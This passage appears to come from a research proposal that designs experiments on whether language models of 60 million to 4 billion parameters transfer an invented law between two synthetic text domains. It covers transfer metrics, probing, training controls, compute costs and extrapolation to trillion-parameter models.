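The chemistry texts describe meetings at dawn and at dusk, but the court texts describe only dawn. The withheld questions are about dusk meetings at court. The dusk rule doesn't follow from the dawn rule, so a network that keeps the two fields apart can only guess. To answer without guessing, a network must match offices with substances and apply the dusk rule it learned from the chemistry texts.

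The dawn results are enough to do this without a dictionary, because only one way of matching the items makes all the results agree. Let φ be a rule that assigns each number a different number and preserves the dawn law, so that φ(a² + b) = φ(a)² + φ(b). Setting a = 0 gives φ(0) = 0. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives φ(1) = φ(1)², so φ(1) must be 1, since 0 is already taken. Setting a = 1 then gives φ(1 + b) = 1 + φ(b), and counting up from zero shows that φ leaves every number unchanged. Other primes above 2 work equally well in place of 97.

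The experimenter mixes examples from both fields into ordinary web text and trains networks with 60 million, 250 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The law appears once in every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million tokens, and 0%, 5% or 50% of its examples are paired. A paired example states the same dawn result in both vocabularies and never mentions dusk. At each frequency, the total number of examples stays the same, so that more pairing doesn't also mean more training on the law.

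These choices give nine combinations of frequency and pairing. To avoid nine separate runs at each size, the experimenter can plant nine laws in the same text, each with its own prime number and its own two fields. The experimenter can then change which prime goes with which combination from run to run. One run with a single law would show whether the laws interfere with each other. A pilot should check that the networks can learn the law within the chemistry text alone. In the injected-task runs, only larger models learned modular addition well enough to answer new pairs, so the smaller networks may need an easier law.

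### Measuring transfer and sharing

The main measurement is how well a network answers the withheld questions, compared with how well it knows the dusk rule in chemistry:

T = (c − g)/(s − g)

Here c is the network's accuracy on court questions about dusk, s is its accuracy on chemistry questions about dusk for pairs it never saw in training, and g is the guessing rate, 1/97. If a network answers 80% of the chemistry questions and 20% of the court questions correctly, T is 0.24. T is meaningless when s is close to g, because the network then has no dusk rule to transfer.

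To look for shared features, the experimenter trains a probe to read the hidden numbers from the network's activity on chemistry texts, then tests it on court texts. To check whether the network uses these features, the experimenter shifts its activity along the directions found in chemistry to change the number it represents for an office. If the network has one representation for both fields, it should answer as though it had read the name of a different office.

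A third measurement is whether learning one field speeds up learning the other. In some additional pairs of fields, the court texts begin halfway through training, after the network has learned the chemistry. In a comparison set, the chemistry obeys a different law from the court texts, which controls for the general benefit of earlier training. If the network needs 30,000 court examples after chemistry with a different law but 10,000 after chemistry with the same law, the shared law has made learning three times as fast.

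To test the effect of reasoning time, the experimenter would first give the networks a short period of further training on other invented fields, teaching them to write out the correspondence and then apply the rule. This is necessary because networks trained only to predict text haven't learned to use reasoning time. The experimenter would then test them with 0, 50 and 500 intermediate tokens.

The control starts from a unified solution. Before training, the experimenter gives each office the same starting values as the matching substance, then lets them diverge during training, as Howe and Wingate did for cloned words. This control distinguishes the smallest network that can keep the link once it has it from the smallest that finds the link by itself, whereas an ordinary comparison mixes up the two sizes.

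### What would each explanation predict?

| Reason for poor transfer | More parameters | More paired data | More reasoning time | Small network with a unified start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No room to store the law | Transfer rises | Little change | Little change | Loses the link |
| Training overwrites rare examples | Transfer rises, most for rare laws | Little change | Little change | Keeps the link only for frequent laws |
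| Separate copies | Little change | Transfer rises, perhaps suddenly | Some rise if the network can translate in writing | Keeps the link |
| The law is shared but the network doesn't use it | Some rise if added layers help | Little change | Transfer rises | Shares features but still answers badly |

Varying only the number of parameters can't show whether a network lacks room for a law or keeps forgetting it. Varying how often examples of the law appear in training can, because more frequent examples should help if training keeps overwriting the law, but do little if the network can't hold it. A network might also store a separate copy of the law for each field, or share one copy across fields but sometimes fail to use it. Changing the features that represent the law in chemistry distinguishes these two cases, because it affects answers about courts only if the copy is shared and the network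 uses it to answer.

A network may have more than one defect. For example, it could need both paired data to link the fields and reasoning time to use the link, so that neither would help much by itself. The experimenter should therefore also increase both together.

Three results together would refute the claim that size is the limit for networks in this range. Small networks with a unified start would keep T near 1, T from ordinary starts would stay flat up to 4 billion parameters, and paired data or reasoning time would raise T without added parameters. The first two results would have to hold after training until the loss stopped falling. If nothing raised T, the law might just be too hard to transfer, and the experiment would show little about size.

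The claim would gain strong support if T rose with size on the same data, the advantage remained at equal loss, and a small network trained ten times longer never caught up. Networks might also keep the link at 60 million parameters but find it by themselves only at 4 billion. In that case, small models would have room for the abstraction but still be too small to learn it, as Gwern suspects. His proposed test is a search for a better training schedule for arithmetic, so it wouldn't reveal this difference.

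The experiment should also train each model size from at least three random starts. Most of Howe and Wingate's results come from single runs, and an effect that appears suddenly could easily come from one lucky start. A difference between sizes should count only if it is clearly larger than the differences between runs of the same size.

### What would it cost?

An NVIDIA H100, a common processor for training, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at 40% of its peak speed. By the 6ND rule, Howe and Wingate's largest network took about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take one H100 three weeks. Huang and colleagues' largest model, with 4 billion parameters, would have taken about 3,500 processor hours if it read all 210 billion tokens.

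At the same rate, the main runs would take about 13,000 hours with three random starts for each size. The control would add 4,400 hours with one start per size. Training the two smallest networks on 2 trillion tokens, to see whether they catch up, would add about 7,000 hours. The total is about 25,000 hours, or $50,000 to $100,000 at $2 to $4 an hour. Pilots, failed runs and the lower efficiency of small networks on these processors would raise the cost.

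A university group could afford this experiment, which would take about 3.6 × 10²² operations. Faisal reports from Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶.

### From 4 billion parameters to trillions

Kimi K3 has 700 times as many total parameters as the largest network in this design and 26 times as many active ones. The four sizes cover only a 67-fold range, so applying the trend to Kimi K3 would mean extrapolating far beyond the experiment. This is riskier because results can change suddenly. In Howe and Wingate's networks, paired data did almost nothing for most numbers of codes but worked with eight. A result that stays flat up to 4 billion parameters might also change suddenly at 40 billion.

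Varying the law's frequency gives a better basis for extrapolation. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with biographies, a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. If transfer followed the same rule, a law that a network of 4 billion parameters could transfer at one example per million tokens would need only about one per 1.9 billion in Kimi K3, which is 700 times larger. The experiment can check whether any such rule holds across the network sizes it tests. If one does, results for frequent laws in small networks can help predict how large networks handle rare ones. If transfer doesn't depend on size at any frequency, there is no trend to suggest that trillions of parameters would help, though a sudden change would remain possible.

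Mixture-of-experts models need separate runs, because their total and active parameters may affect transfer differently. Matching the invented fields is easier than matching real ones such as ecology and marketing because every office has a counterpart among the substances, but it is also harder because the invented fields share no special terms or formulas.

A developer could reach the sizes in dispute most directly by planting the fields in models it already intends to train. One short example per million tokens would take up roughly a hundred-thousandth of the text and add almost nothing to the cost of training. A developer that trains several sizes on the same data could include the examples in all of them and compare transfer between models with billions of parameters and models with trillions.
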